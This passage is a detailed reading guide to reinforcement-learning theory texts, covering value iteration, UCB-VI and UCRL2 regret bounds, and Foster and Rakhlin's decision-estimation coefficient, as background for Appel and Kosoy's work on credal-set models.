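Value iteration starts with a guess, such as $Q = 0$ everywhere, inserts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations to get a new guess, and repeats. On the working machine, the first pass gives the levers values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so lever 1 looks best. The second pass gives 0.9, 1.391 and 1.191, and lever 2 has the highest value from then on.

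The values converge because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 for every state and action. The update adds the same rewards to both, which leaves the difference unchanged. Taking the highest value in each next state and averaging over next states can't increase the largest difference, and the discount of 0.99 reduces it to at most 9.9. An update that shrinks every distance in this way is called a contraction.

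$Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equations, so the update leaves it unchanged. The distance between the current guess and $Q^*$ therefore falls by at least 1% per pass, and at least halves every 69 passes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the distance starts at no more than 100 and is at most 0.66 after 500 passes.

A good policy needs more accuracy than that. If every value is within $e$ of the truth, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value can still lose up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or $200e$ here, because it may make a slightly wrong choice in every round. Theorem 1.12 takes this into account. The policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after

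$$k \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

passes, which is 991 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. On the jamming machine two passes were enough to find the right policy, although the value of a working machine was then 1.391 instead of 50. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same relative accuracy, the theorem requires 77 passes, so the cost grows a little faster than the effective horizon.

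If the problem ends after a fixed number of steps $H$, planning does not need a discount or a contraction. The agent computes the values for the last step, then works backward one step at a time, and has the exact answer after $H$ passes. The exploration algorithm in chapter 7 plans this way.

### UCB-VI

Chapter 7 treats episodic problems. In each of $K$ episodes, the agent starts from the same state and acts for $H$ steps. The benchmark is an agent that follows the best policy in every episode. The learning agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, so it has to learn only the transition probabilities. These may differ from step to step, so there is one distribution for each step, state and action. We use $H = 10$, with $S = 20$ states and $A = 4$ actions, which makes 800 distributions.

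Random exploration can fail badly here. Suppose the only reward is at the end of a ten-step chain. At each step, one of four actions moves the agent forward, and the other three make the reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward about once in $4^{10}$ episodes, or about once in a million.

UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) extends the optimism of UCB to whole plans. Before each episode, the agent does the following:

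1. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts. If it has taken an action 50 times in some state at some step, and 10 of those led to state 7, it estimates a probability of 0.2.
2. It adds a bonus of $2H\sqrt{L/N}$ to the reward of each action. Here $N$ is the number of times it has taken the action in that state at that step, and $L$ is a logarithm, about 33 for 160,000 episodes.
3. It plans backwards from the last step, as if the estimated probabilities and the increased rewards were correct. It caps every value at $H$, since no policy can earn more.

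It then follows the plan for one episode and updates its counts.

The bonus in our example is about $115/\sqrt{N}$. It exceeds 10 until the agent has taken the action 132 times, so until then the cap applies and the action has the highest possible value. Each step has 80 state-action pairs and an episode tests one of them, so testing every pair 132 times takes at least 10,560 episodes. The planning step also carries bonuses backwards. If the agent has rarely tried an action in a state six steps away, the actions that lead there gain value, so the agent deliberately goes there.

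### From optimism to a regret bound

The proof first shows by induction that the planned values are never below the optimal values. This is true at the end of an episode, where all values are zero. If it is true at step $h+1$, then only errors in the estimated probabilities could make an action's planned value too low at step $h$. The bonus is large enough to cover the effect of those errors on the optimal values, so the claim also holds at step $h$, and therefore at every step back to the start.

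Regret in an episode is therefore at most the planned value minus the value the policy really has. Write $\hat V$ for planned values, $V^\pi$ for real ones, $b$ for the bonus, and $\hat P$ and $P$ for the estimated and true transition probabilities. For the action $a$ that the policy takes in state $s$,

$$\hat V_h(s) - V^\pi_h(s) \;\leq\; b_h(s,a) + (\hat P_h - P_h)\cdot \hat V_{h+1} + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s') - V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\right].$$

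Agarwal and colleagues leave this step to the reader. You can prove it by subtracting the policy's own Bellman equation from the planning update, then adding and subtracting $P_h\cdot\hat V_{h+1}$. The last term is the same difference one step later, so repeating the argument turns regret into a sum of bonuses and model errors along the agent's path.

The model errors are harder to bound than the bonuses, because the agent computes $\hat V$ from the same data as $\hat P$. As in part I of the learning-theory text, the proof therefore bounds the error for all candidates at once. It takes a union bound over a fine grid of value functions. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $S$, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The resulting bound on the model error is $8H\sqrt{SL/N}$, about 18 times the bonus in our example.

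Both quantities shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and each visit to a state and action increases $N$. Added up over all visits, $1/\sqrt{N}$ comes to at most $2H\sqrt{SAK}$. This leads to Theorem 7.1, by which

$$\text{expected regret} \;\leq\; 10H^2S\sqrt{AK\ln(SAH^2K^2)}.$$

The last line of the printed proof uses $H\sqrt{SAK}$ for the sum, which is half of what the preceding lemma gives. The argument therefore supports a constant of 20 instead of 10, but the rate is the same.

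### When the bounds stop being vacuous

The agent can earn at most 10 per episode, so regret can't exceed $HK = 10K$. Without the constant and the logarithm, the bound is $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, which falls below $HK$ once $K$ exceeds $H^2S^2A = 160{,}000$. With the printed constant and the logarithm, the bound for this 20-state problem falls below $HK$ after about 800 million episodes, or 8 billion steps, which would take about 250 years at one step per second. With the constant of 20, it takes about 3.4 billion episodes.

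Section 7.4 proves a sharper rate for the same algorithm, following a 2017 paper by Azar, Osband and Munos. The proof splits $\hat V$ into the optimal value function, which doesn't depend on the data, and the remaining difference. The first part doesn't need the grid, and the second shrinks as the agent learns. This reduces the main term of the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or 4.5 in the example, to $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, but adds a second term of $H^3S^2A$.

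| Bound | Episodes needed, rate only | Episodes needed, with printed constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| First bound (Theorem 7.1) | 160,000 | 800 million |
| Main term of the sharper bound | 8,000 | 180 million |
| Whole sharper bound (Theorem 7.6) | 200,000 | 1.5 billion |

Because of the second term, the sharper bound with the printed constants is lower than the first one only after about 4.8 billion episodes. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the best rates then known held only once the agent had a reasonably accurate model, so careless constants alone don't account for the extra term. They list removing this accuracy condition as an open question. They also note that a different bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, can still improve the dependence on $H$ because it gives narrower intervals when outcomes vary little.

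### Chapters by level of reading

Chapters 1 and 7 are the most important for checking Appel and Kosoy's application to MDPs. Readers who only want to follow it need the definitions, the algorithm and the statement of the theorem.

| Chapters | Needed for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.2 | Following | MDPs, policies, values and the Bellman equations |
| 7.1, 7.2 and Theorem 7.1 | Following | Why exploration needs planning, and how UCB-VI does it |
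| 1.3 | Checking | Contraction and the convergence of value iteration |
| 7.3 and appendix A | Checking | The regret proof and the inequalities it uses |
| 7.4 | Extending | The sharper rate |
| 5, 8, 9 | Extending | Learning with too many states to count |
| 2 | Optional | Learning from a simulator that can start in any state |
| 6 | Optional | Bandits, which the bandit text covers in more detail |
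| 3, 4, 10 | Optional | Approximate values, learning from stored data, and a special case |
| 11–14 | Optional | Policy gradients, including methods common in practice |
| 15 | Optional | Learning from demonstrations |
| 16, 17 | Optional | Linear control, and the stub on hidden states |

Chapter 8 follows naturally from the linear bandits in the bandit text. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action, and the number of states may be infinite. The agent keeps a matrix of the features it has seen, as in a linear bandit. If each feature marks one state-action pair, the matrix is diagonal and contains the visit counts, so the chapter's algorithm generalizes UCB-VI. The chapter needs an assumption this strong because the lower bounds in chapter 5 rule out efficient learning in a very large MDP when the agent knows nothing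 about its structure. Chapter 9 covers weaker assumptions and is good preparation for the decision-making notes.

### One interaction without resets

The exploration theorems in chapters 7 and 8 all assume that the agent returns to the start after $H$ steps, so a mistake in one episode can lose at most $H$ in reward. Kosoy's agenda is mainly about an agent in a single world that never resets, where an early mistake can affect every later reward. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs is episodic, so the monograph prepares readers well for that paper but less well for the agenda as a whole.

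The discounted problems in chapter 1 have no resets, but they don't fill the gap. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the first 500 rounds carry 99.3% of the total weight, so if an agent needs millions of rounds to learn, the rewards it earns afterward count for almost nothing. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) observe in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that discounting makes a problem similar to a series of trials of constant length, because only a limited number of steps matter. A discounted guarantee for one long interaction is informative only if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to give the agent time to learn.

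### Average reward and diameter

Another way to score an unending interaction is by its long-run average reward per step. Jaksch and colleagues compare the learner's total reward over $T$ steps with $T\rho^*$, where $\rho^*$ is the highest average reward any policy can achieve. Chapter 38 of the bandit text is the best place among the four texts to learn about this setting, although readers don't need it to follow the papers.

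The Bellman equation changes to

$$\rho^* + v(s) = \max_a\left(r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v(s')\right]\right),$$

where $v(s)$ measures how good it is to be in state $s$ compared with other states. For the jamming machine, $\rho^*$ is 0.5, from lever 2. If we set $v$ to 0 for the working machine, it is −0.5 for the jammed one, since a jam costs one round of lever 2. Lever 1 then gives $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which is less than 0.5. There is no discount factor in the equation, so the contraction proof no longer works, and the theory needs assumptions about which states the agent can reach.

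For this purpose, Jaksch and colleagues introduce the diameter $D$. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these average step counts over all pairs of states. The jamming machine has a diameter of 1. If a jam cleared with probability 0.05 per round, the diameter would be 20. If a jam never cleared, the diameter would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

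Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps the set of MDPs that are plausible given the data. It finds the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. The agent replans only when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled since the last plan. Replanning becomes rarer as these counts grow, which matters because after a change of plan the agent may need many steps to reach another part of the MDP. Unlike UCB-VI, UCRL2 also learns the rewards, and it doesn't need to know $D$.

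With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

For $D = 10$, $S = 20$ and $A = 4$, the rate alone stops being vacuous after 160,000 steps, with the diameter playing a role like that of the episode length. Including the constant and logarithm, with $\delta = 0.05$, raises this to about 4.7 billion steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee expected regret below $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on every MDP of a given size, provided there are at least ten states and ten actions and the diameter is fairly large. With $S = 20$, $A = 10$, $D = 30$ and a million steps, every algorithm has expected regret of at least 1,160 on some MDP of this size. The upper bound for UCRL2 is about 260 million, though regret can't exceed one million in that many steps. The two theorems are therefore little help in estimating how much an agent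 would lose, but they show which features of the environment matter and that regret has to grow with the diameter.

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, reduce the rate of the upper bound to $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$ for a variant of the algorithm, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that an action can lead to. With $\Gamma = 2$, $D = 10$ and $S = 20$, this is a tenth of the earlier rate.

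Jaksch and colleagues also point out that some earlier work used a different benchmark, an optimal policy that starts from whatever state the learner has reached. If an agent permanently jams a machine, no policy can earn anything from there, so by that measure the agent has no further regret. Measured against the optimal average reward, it loses 0.5 in every round. Anyone reading a regret theorem for safety purposes should check which benchmark it uses.

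The paper also covers environments that change a limited number of times, where regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. According to Jaksch and colleagues, other researchers had shown that an opponent who sets rewards in response to the learner's behaviour can force regret to grow linearly against the best fixed policy. Nature can respond similarly in Kosoy's theory, which helps explain why she chose a weaker benchmark.

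### Other textbooks

The monograph moves quickly, and its first chapter leaves several proofs to the reader. Mannor, Mansour and Tamar (2026) wrote *Reinforcement Learning Foundations* for an advanced undergraduate course. It starts earlier, with deterministic problems and Markov chains, and reaches discounted MDPs in chapter 6. Cambridge University Press scheduled the 350-page book for the end of July 2026 and describes its proofs as complete. Mannor and colleagues last updated the draft on their website in November 2024.

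Their book is the better choice for someone who found the Bellman equations above difficult. It doesn't replace the monograph for regret theory, because only the last of its 14 chapters is about regret minimization. Its table of contents lists no chapter on average reward. Puterman and Chan's *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers planning for average reward, and its first five chapters are free as preprints. Szepesvári's *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning* (2010) is useful for looking up what was known about a particular algorithm at the time, and his page for the book lists corrections.

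Many people recommend Sutton and Barto's textbook first, and Jiang listed it among the books to consult for his 2018 course on statistical reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 1998) explains the main methods very clearly, including dynamic programming and learning from the difference between successive predictions. But Jaksch and colleagues note that the book's approach evaluates the policy an agent has learned, while regret theory measures what the agent loses during learning.

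The three-lever example shows the difference. An agent that pulls levers at random for 1,000 rounds will almost certainly have identified lever 1 as the best by the end, but its expected regret is about 333. UCB's regret over the same period is at most 118. The policies the two agents have learned would be rated about equally. A reader of Sutton and Barto will understand what both agents do and could program them, but will not have practised the concentration arguments and visit counting that prove the bound of 118. The book gives good intuition to someone new to reinforcement learning, while readers who already know what policies and value functions are can go straight to the monograph.

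The original papers are the next step for readers who want to extend the theory. Rifaki's *Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning Reading List*, updated in August 2026, lists the paper by Azar and colleagues first and the one by Jaksch and colleagues second. The Jaksch paper is more useful for work on agents that never restart.

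## Interactive decision making from Foster and Rakhlin

The regret proofs for UCB, linear bandits and UCB-VI follow the same plan, but each needs its own confidence intervals and its own argument for why they shrink. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) look for one method that covers all these problems. They split the agent into an estimator, which predicts the outcome of every action from past data, and an exploration rule, which uses those predictions to set the probability of taking each action. With the right rule, regret is small whenever the predictions are accurate for the actions the agent takes. This reduces exploration to online estimation, which means prediction from data that arrive one at a time.

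### Two versions of the text

The first version of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* appeared in December 2023 as lecture notes that grew out of Rakhlin's course at MIT. Kosoy had published her reading list the month before, which may be why it instead includes *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, by Foster, Golowich and Han (2023).

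A revision released after February 2025 is labelled a monograph and runs to just over 200 pages. Its chapter numbers have changed, so older references can point to the wrong chapter. Readers of Appel and Kosoy most need the chapters on structured bandits and general decision making, which were Chapters 4 and 6 in the lecture notes and are now Chapters 5 and 7. The chapter numbers below are from the revision.

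### The order of the chapters

| Chapter | What it adds | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Estimation from a fixed data set and from data that arrive in sequence | Basic probability |
| 3 | Bandits with finitely many arms: UCB, Thompson sampling, Exp3 | Concentration inequalities and online learning from 2 |
| 4 | Contextual bandits, the failure of optimism, inverse gap weighting | Online estimation from 2, the UCB argument from 3 |
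| 5 | Very many or infinitely many actions, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) | Inverse gap weighting from 4; section 5.5 also uses Thompson sampling from 3 |
| 6 | MDPs with finitely many states, UCB-VI | Optimism from 3; section 6.7 also uses 5 |
| 7 | One framework for all the problems above | The DEC from 5, with MDPs from 6 as an example |
| 8 | Lower bounds on regret | 7 |
| 9 | MDPs with too many states to count | Linear bandits from 4, and 6 and 7 |

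Two lines of argument, optimism and the reduction to estimation, run through the book. Optimism starts in section 3.4 and continues in 4.2, 4.3, 6.5, 6.6 and 9.2, but readers who know the bandit text and the RL monograph have already seen most of it. The reduction to estimation is the reason to read this book. It starts in chapter 2 and continues in sections 4.5 to 4.7 and chapters 5, 7 and 8. Readers short of time can skip most of chapter 6. A course syllabus that cites the book (Rakhlin, 2025) goes straight from structured bandits to the general framework.

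### Where optimism fails

Section 4.4 gives an example in which an optimistic agent does as badly as possible. There are 1,000 contexts, and the agent sees a new one in each round. It chooses between action 1, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and action 2, which always gives 0. The hypothesis class contains the true reward function and 1,000 false ones. Each false one is wrong about a single context, where it assigns a reward of 0 to action 1 and 1 to action 2.

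In a new context, the agent has no data that rule out the false hypothesis, so action 2 could still give a reward of 1, while action 1 gives at most 0.5. An optimistic agent therefore takes action 2 and gets a reward of 0. This happens in every new context, so its regret after 1,000 rounds is 500, the largest possible. If its confidence sets are as wide as Foster and Rakhlin's general recipe makes them (for a failure probability of 5%), the agent would also take action 2 on the next 79 visits to each context.

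In supervised learning, a class of 1,001 hypotheses is small because the required sample size depends on the logarithm of the class size, which is about 6.9. Optimism loses this advantage because a single hypothesis still consistent with the data can make an action look worth trying, even if the other thousand predict a low reward for it.

### Inverse gap weighting

The remedy starts with a more moderate estimate, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses and gives more weight to those that fit the past data. At the start of the example, only one hypothesis in 1,001 predicts any reward for action 2 in the current context. The average prediction is 0.4995 for action 1 and 0.001 for action 2.

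The agent can't simply take the action with the highest estimate, since it might never discover that another one is better. It therefore takes each action $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 2\gamma\,(\hat f(\hat a) - \hat f(a))},$$

where $\hat f(a)$ is the estimated reward and $\hat a$ is the action with the highest estimate. The number $\gamma$ controls how much the agent explores, and $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is inverse gap weighting: the larger an action's estimated gap, the less often the agent takes it.

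Suppose the estimates for the three levers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\gamma = 10$, the agent pulls them with probabilities 82%, 11% and 8%. With $\gamma = 100$, the probabilities are 98%, 1.2% and 0.8%. In the example with 1,000 contexts, $\gamma = 17$ is a suitable value. The agent then takes action 2 in about 5.5% of rounds, and its expected regret is about 28 instead of 500.

For $k$ actions, the rule guarantees that

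$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[f^*(a^*) - f^*(a)\right] \;\leq\; \frac{k}{\gamma} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[(\hat f(a) - f^*(a))^2\right],$$

where $f^*$ is the true expected reward and $a^*$ the best action. The left side is the regret in one round. The last term is $\gamma$ times the squared error of the estimate, averaged over the agent's own choices. The inequality holds for every estimate and every truth, which is surprising, because the estimate can be far off for an action the agent hardly ever takes.

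The proof splits the regret into three parts.

- **Loss from exploring, if the estimate were correct.** An action with estimated gap $g$ contributes $g/(\lambda + 2\gamma g)$, which is less than $1/(2\gamma)$. The action with the highest estimate contributes nothing, so the total is at most $(k-1)/(2\gamma)$.
- **Overestimation of the agent's own reward.** This is at most $1/(2\gamma)$ plus $\gamma/2$ times the squared error, because $x \leq 1/(2\gamma) + \gamma x^2/2$ for every $x$.
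- **Underestimation of the best action.** Let $g$ be this action's estimated gap, $p$ its probability and $e$ the amount by which the estimate is too low. The loss is $e - g$, and $e$ is at most $\gamma p e^2/2 + 1/(2\gamma p)$. By the formula for the probabilities, $1/p = \lambda + 2\gamma g$, so the last term equals $\lambda/(2\gamma) + g$. The gap cancels, and since $\lambda$ is at most $k$, what remains is at most $k/(2\gamma)$ plus $\gamma/2$ times the squared error.

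The parts add up to the bound above. The cancellation in the third part explains the choice of formula. An action that looks worse than the best-looking action by $g$ can be the best one only if the estimates are wrong by a correspondingly large amount, and the agent takes that action just often enough for such an error to count in the bound.

Summed over $T$ rounds, the regret is at most $kT/\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the total squared error. The algorithm, SquareCB, improves on a simpler one that explores uniformly in a fixed share of the rounds. With ten actions, 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, the regret bound, ignoring constants, is about 8,300 for SquareCB and 41,000 for uniform exploration. Foster and Rakhlin report that SquareCB ships in Meta's Pearl library and in Vowpal Wabbit, the engine behind Azure Personalizer.

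### The DEC as a game

Inverse gap weighting treats the actions as unrelated, so its regret bound grows with the number of actions. The method is useless with infinitely many actions, and it ignores what one action can reveal about others. In these cases, the agent can find a good exploration rule by solving a game.

A model $M$ specifies, for each action $a$, a distribution $M(a)$ over everything the agent may observe, including the reward. Write $f^M(a)$ for the expected reward, $a_M$ for the best action under $M$, and $\bar M$ for the agent's current estimate. The DEC, which first appeared in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), is

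$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M}, \bar M) = \min_{p}\; \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[f^M(a_M) - f^M(a) - \gamma\, D_H^2\big(M(a), \bar M(a)\big)\right].$$

The learner moves first and chooses $p$, a probability for each action. An opponent who knows $p$ then chooses a model $M$ from the hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, aiming to make the learner's regret under that model, $f^M(a_M) - f^M(a)$, high. But the opponent incurs a penalty if the learner's actions would reveal that the estimate $\bar M$ is wrong. The penalty is $\gamma$ times $D_H^2$, which measures how strongly the outcome of an action distinguishes $M$ from $\bar M$. The DEC is small if the learner can choose $p$ so that, under any model with high regret, its actions would also reveal that $\bar M$ is wrong.

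### Hellinger distance

For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a finite set of outcomes, the squared Hellinger distance is

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 0 if they are equal and 2 if they have no possible outcome in common. For two levers that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.010. It is also about 0.010 for a lever that never pays and one that pays 1% of the time, although the difference in expected reward is a tenth as large. The distance reflects how much data an agent needs to tell the levers apart, which is on the order of a hundred pulls in both cases.

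In the chapter on structured bandits, Foster and Rakhlin use the squared difference in expected reward instead. They need the Hellinger distance in chapter 7, where an outcome can contain much more than a reward. In an episodic MDP, for example, an "action" is a whole policy, and its outcome is the full record of the episode. The problem from the RL monograph with 20 states, four actions and ten steps has about $10^{120}$ deterministic policies, so the agent can't test them one by one. But a single episode gives information about a huge number of them, and the Hellinger distance accounts for this.

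To illustrate the game, suppose nine levers pay with probability 0.5, one pays with probability 0.54, and an eleventh never pays but displays the number of the best lever. The agent has no data yet, so its estimate is the average of the ten possible models. Without the eleventh lever, its best choice is to pull the other ten at random, which gives a regret of 0.036 per round. With $\gamma = 120$, the opponent's penalty is 0.017, so the game's value is about 0.019.

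If the agent now pulls the eleventh lever with probability 0.001, its regret hardly changes, at 0.0365. But the display separates each model sharply from the average, with a squared distance of 1.37, so the penalty rises to 0.18 and the opponent's score becomes negative. An agent that solves the game therefore pulls this lever occasionally, unlike an optimistic agent.

### The regret bound of the E2D algorithm

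In each round, the Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm (E2D) obtains a model $\hat M_t$ from the estimator and solves the game with $\bar M = \hat M_t$ to get the probabilities $p_t$. It then draws an action from $p_t$ and passes the outcome to the estimator.

The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. Let $M^*$ be the true model, which must belong to the class. In round $t$, subtract the penalty from the regret and add it back:

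$$\text{regret}_t = \left(\text{regret}_t - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_t}\left[D_H^2(M^*(a), \hat M_t(a))\right]\right) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_t}\left[D_H^2(M^*(a), \hat M_t(a))\right].$$

The part in large brackets is the opponent's score for choosing $M^*$. The learner chose $p_t$ to keep the highest possible score down to the DEC, so this part can't exceed the DEC. Summing over $T$ rounds gives

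$$\text{expected regret} \;\leq\; T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{Est},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is the largest DEC for any estimate the algorithm might use, and $\mathrm{Est}$ is the expected total of the squared distances between the estimates and the truth.

As an example, a bandit problem might have ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 models. Because the rewards lie in this range, the squared difference between two expected rewards is at most the squared Hellinger distance between the reward distributions. The guarantee for inverse gap weighting therefore implies that the DEC is at most $10/\gamma$.

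For the estimation error, chapter 2 analyses a simple Bayesian estimator. It starts with equal weights on the 1,000 models, and after each round it multiplies each weight by the probability the model gave to what happened. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Over the whole sequence, this average assigns the observed outcomes at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the true model assigns them, so the estimator's total logarithmic loss is at most $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ higher than the true model's. The expected difference in logarithmic loss is at least as large as the total squared Hellinger distance, so $\mathrm{Est}$ is at most 6.9 for any number of rounds.

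The regret bound is then

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10}{\gamma} + 6.9\,\gamma.$$

The two terms are equal at $\gamma \approx 120$, where each is about 831, so expected regret is at most about 1,660. Foster and colleagues state the general bound only up to constants, but the steps above keep the constants. The bound is vacuous for about the first 280 rounds. With a million models instead of 1,000, the bound of 1,660 rises to only about 2,350.

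Exp3 has a bound of 679 for the same rewards, arms and rounds, and it doesn't need a class of models, so there is little reason to use E2D for ten unrelated arms. E2D is more useful when the best action depends on a context, or when the actions are related and there are too many to try. The figure of 1,660 stays the same however many contexts there are, even though the benchmark is then the best action in each context.

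### The constrained DEC

The 2021 paper also proved a lower bound on regret in terms of the DEC, but the lower bound didn't match the upper bound. It covered only a limited set of models close to the estimate. It also required the estimate to belong to the class, while the upper bound allowed mixtures of models, such as the average of the ten lever models above.

Foster and colleagues closed both of these gaps with a new version of the coefficient. The constrained DEC replaces the penalty with a strict limit:

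$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M}, \bar M) = \min_p \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[f^M(a_M) - f^M(a)\right] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[D_H^2(M(a), \bar M(a))\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

The opponent may now choose only models that the learner's actions would barely distinguish from the estimate, but it incurs no penalty for choosing them. In the final definition, the estimate can be any mixture of models, and the opponent may also choose the estimate itself as the model, so the learner must also do well if the estimate is right.

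The earlier version, with the penalty, is now called the offset DEC. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon \;\leq\; \min_\gamma \left\{\max(\mathrm{dec}_\gamma, 0) + \gamma\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

For ten arms, the offset DEC is at most $10/\gamma$, which implies that the constrained DEC is at most about $6.3\,\varepsilon$. The constrained DEC can be strictly smaller than the best bound derived from the offset DEC, although in many optimization problems a strict limit and a well-chosen penalty give the same answer.

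Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below $T$ times the constrained DEC at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1/T}$. A refined algorithm, E2D+, achieves regret of $T$ times the constrained DEC at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathrm{Est}/T}$. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 models, these values of $\varepsilon$ are 0.010 and 0.026. If the DEC is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.6, or about 26 for a class of $2^{1000}$ models. Foster and colleagues leave open how estimation error should enter the lower bound and call this a deep issue.

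Both versions have a counterpart for problems where only the quality of the final decision matters. The learner then chooses one distribution for gathering information and another for acting, and only the second counts toward regret. In the example with the display, the learner could pull the eleventh lever in every round of the test period. Using separate distributions can lower the coefficient but cannot raise it.

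### The DEC for convex sets

Appel and Kosoy use models that assign a credal set to each action, and this requires three changes to the constrained DEC.

The distance becomes one-directional. For credal sets $\Psi$ and $\Phi$,

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi}\, \min_{\nu \in \Phi}\, D_H(\mu, \nu).$$

This takes the member of $\Psi$ that is hardest to match and finds the closest member of $\Phi$. The distance is 0 exactly when the estimate's set $\Psi$ lies inside the model's set $\Phi$. Appel and Kosoy include a factor of 1/2 in the squared Hellinger distance that Foster and colleagues omit. A distance of 0.32 in Appel and Kosoy's convention is about 0.45 in Foster and colleagues', so comparing constants requires checking which convention applies.

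The regret term also changes. In the classical definition, both parts of the regret refer to the same model $M$. Appel and Kosoy instead compare the best guarantee under $M$ with the expected reward under the estimate. Suppose $M$ guarantees a payoff probability of 0.7 for lever 1 but only 0.2 for lever 2, and the estimate for lever 2 is 0.75. If both parts used the guarantees, pulling lever 2 would give a regret of 0.5. But if the estimate is right, the agent gets more than the 0.7 it could have guaranteed, so it has no regret. This change is why their regret bound has a separate overestimation term.

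The third change softens the limit on distance. In the fuzzy DEC, the opponent chooses weights for the models that add up to at most 1, and the weighted squared distance must not exceed $\varepsilon^2$. For instance, the model "at least 0.7" has a squared distance of about 0.0055 from an estimate of exactly 0.6. If the limit is half that, the constrained DEC excludes the model, while the fuzzy DEC lets the opponent give it a weight of 1/2, so half of its shortfall of 0.1 counts. A small fuzzy DEC therefore also limits regret under models beyond the distance limit.

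This change also simplifies the theory. For compact hypothesis classes, the fuzzy DEC equals $\min_\gamma\{\max(\mathrm{dec}_\gamma, 0) + \gamma\varepsilon^2\}$, with the offset DEC adapted to credal sets, so a reader who has worked through the offset version can use it to calculate the fuzzy one. In the classical theory, this expression was only an upper bound on the constrained DEC. Appel and Kosoy also show that the worst case always occurs for an estimate that assigns a single distribution to each action. Their proofs of upper bounds can therefore treat the estimate as an ordinary model, even though the hypotheses are sets.

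### How well the notes work as a first text

Foster and Rakhlin explain why they introduce each idea, and inverse gap weighting is a good way to approach the DEC. But they move quickly, covering statistical and online learning in 19 pages in Chapter 2. Chapter 4 relies on a concentration inequality for martingales that they explain only in the appendix. The table of contents lists no exercises, so readers who want to practise checking proofs need another source of problems.

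Many theorems also omit their constants, so a reader can't tell from the statement when a bound stops being vacuous. For example, with five features and a failure probability of 5%, the constants in the proof of the linear bandit theorem give a bound that is vacuous for about 6 million rounds. The технique in chapter 20 of the bandit text gives one that is vacuous for only about 4,500.

Foster and Rakhlin say that they don't treat the computational cost of reinforcement learning systematically. SquareCB is fast, because each round takes one call to the estimator and a few operations per action. E2D generally requires the agent to solve a game in every round. With ten arms and 1,000 models, this is a small linear program that a laptop can solve easily. But with $10^{120}$ policies, the program would be too large to write down, and the agent would need some special structure to exploit.

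The notes are better as a third or fourth text than as a first. A reader who knows chapter 7 of the bandit text, chapter 21 of the learning-theory text and the definition of an MDP has enough background. Following Appel and Kosoy requires sections 4.4 to 4.7, section 5.3 and the first five sections of chapter 7 of the notes. Checking their proofs also requires the rest of chapter 7, chapter 8, and the 2023 paper on E2D+, the algorithm they had to replace. Readers interested only in contextual bandits can stop after chapter 4, as Foster and Rakhlin suggest.

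## What the four texts leave out

Readers who have worked through all four texts can follow most of the regret calculations in the alignment papers, but some of the definitions will still be new, mainly those concerning irreversible actions and credal sets. The proofs also need some topology. The best source for most of this is Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which has five parts and four sections of proofs. Part two, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), restates the classical theory in the form that the later parts generalize. Gelb minimizes loss, which is equivalent to maximizing reward, and the formulas below use reward.

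### Traps

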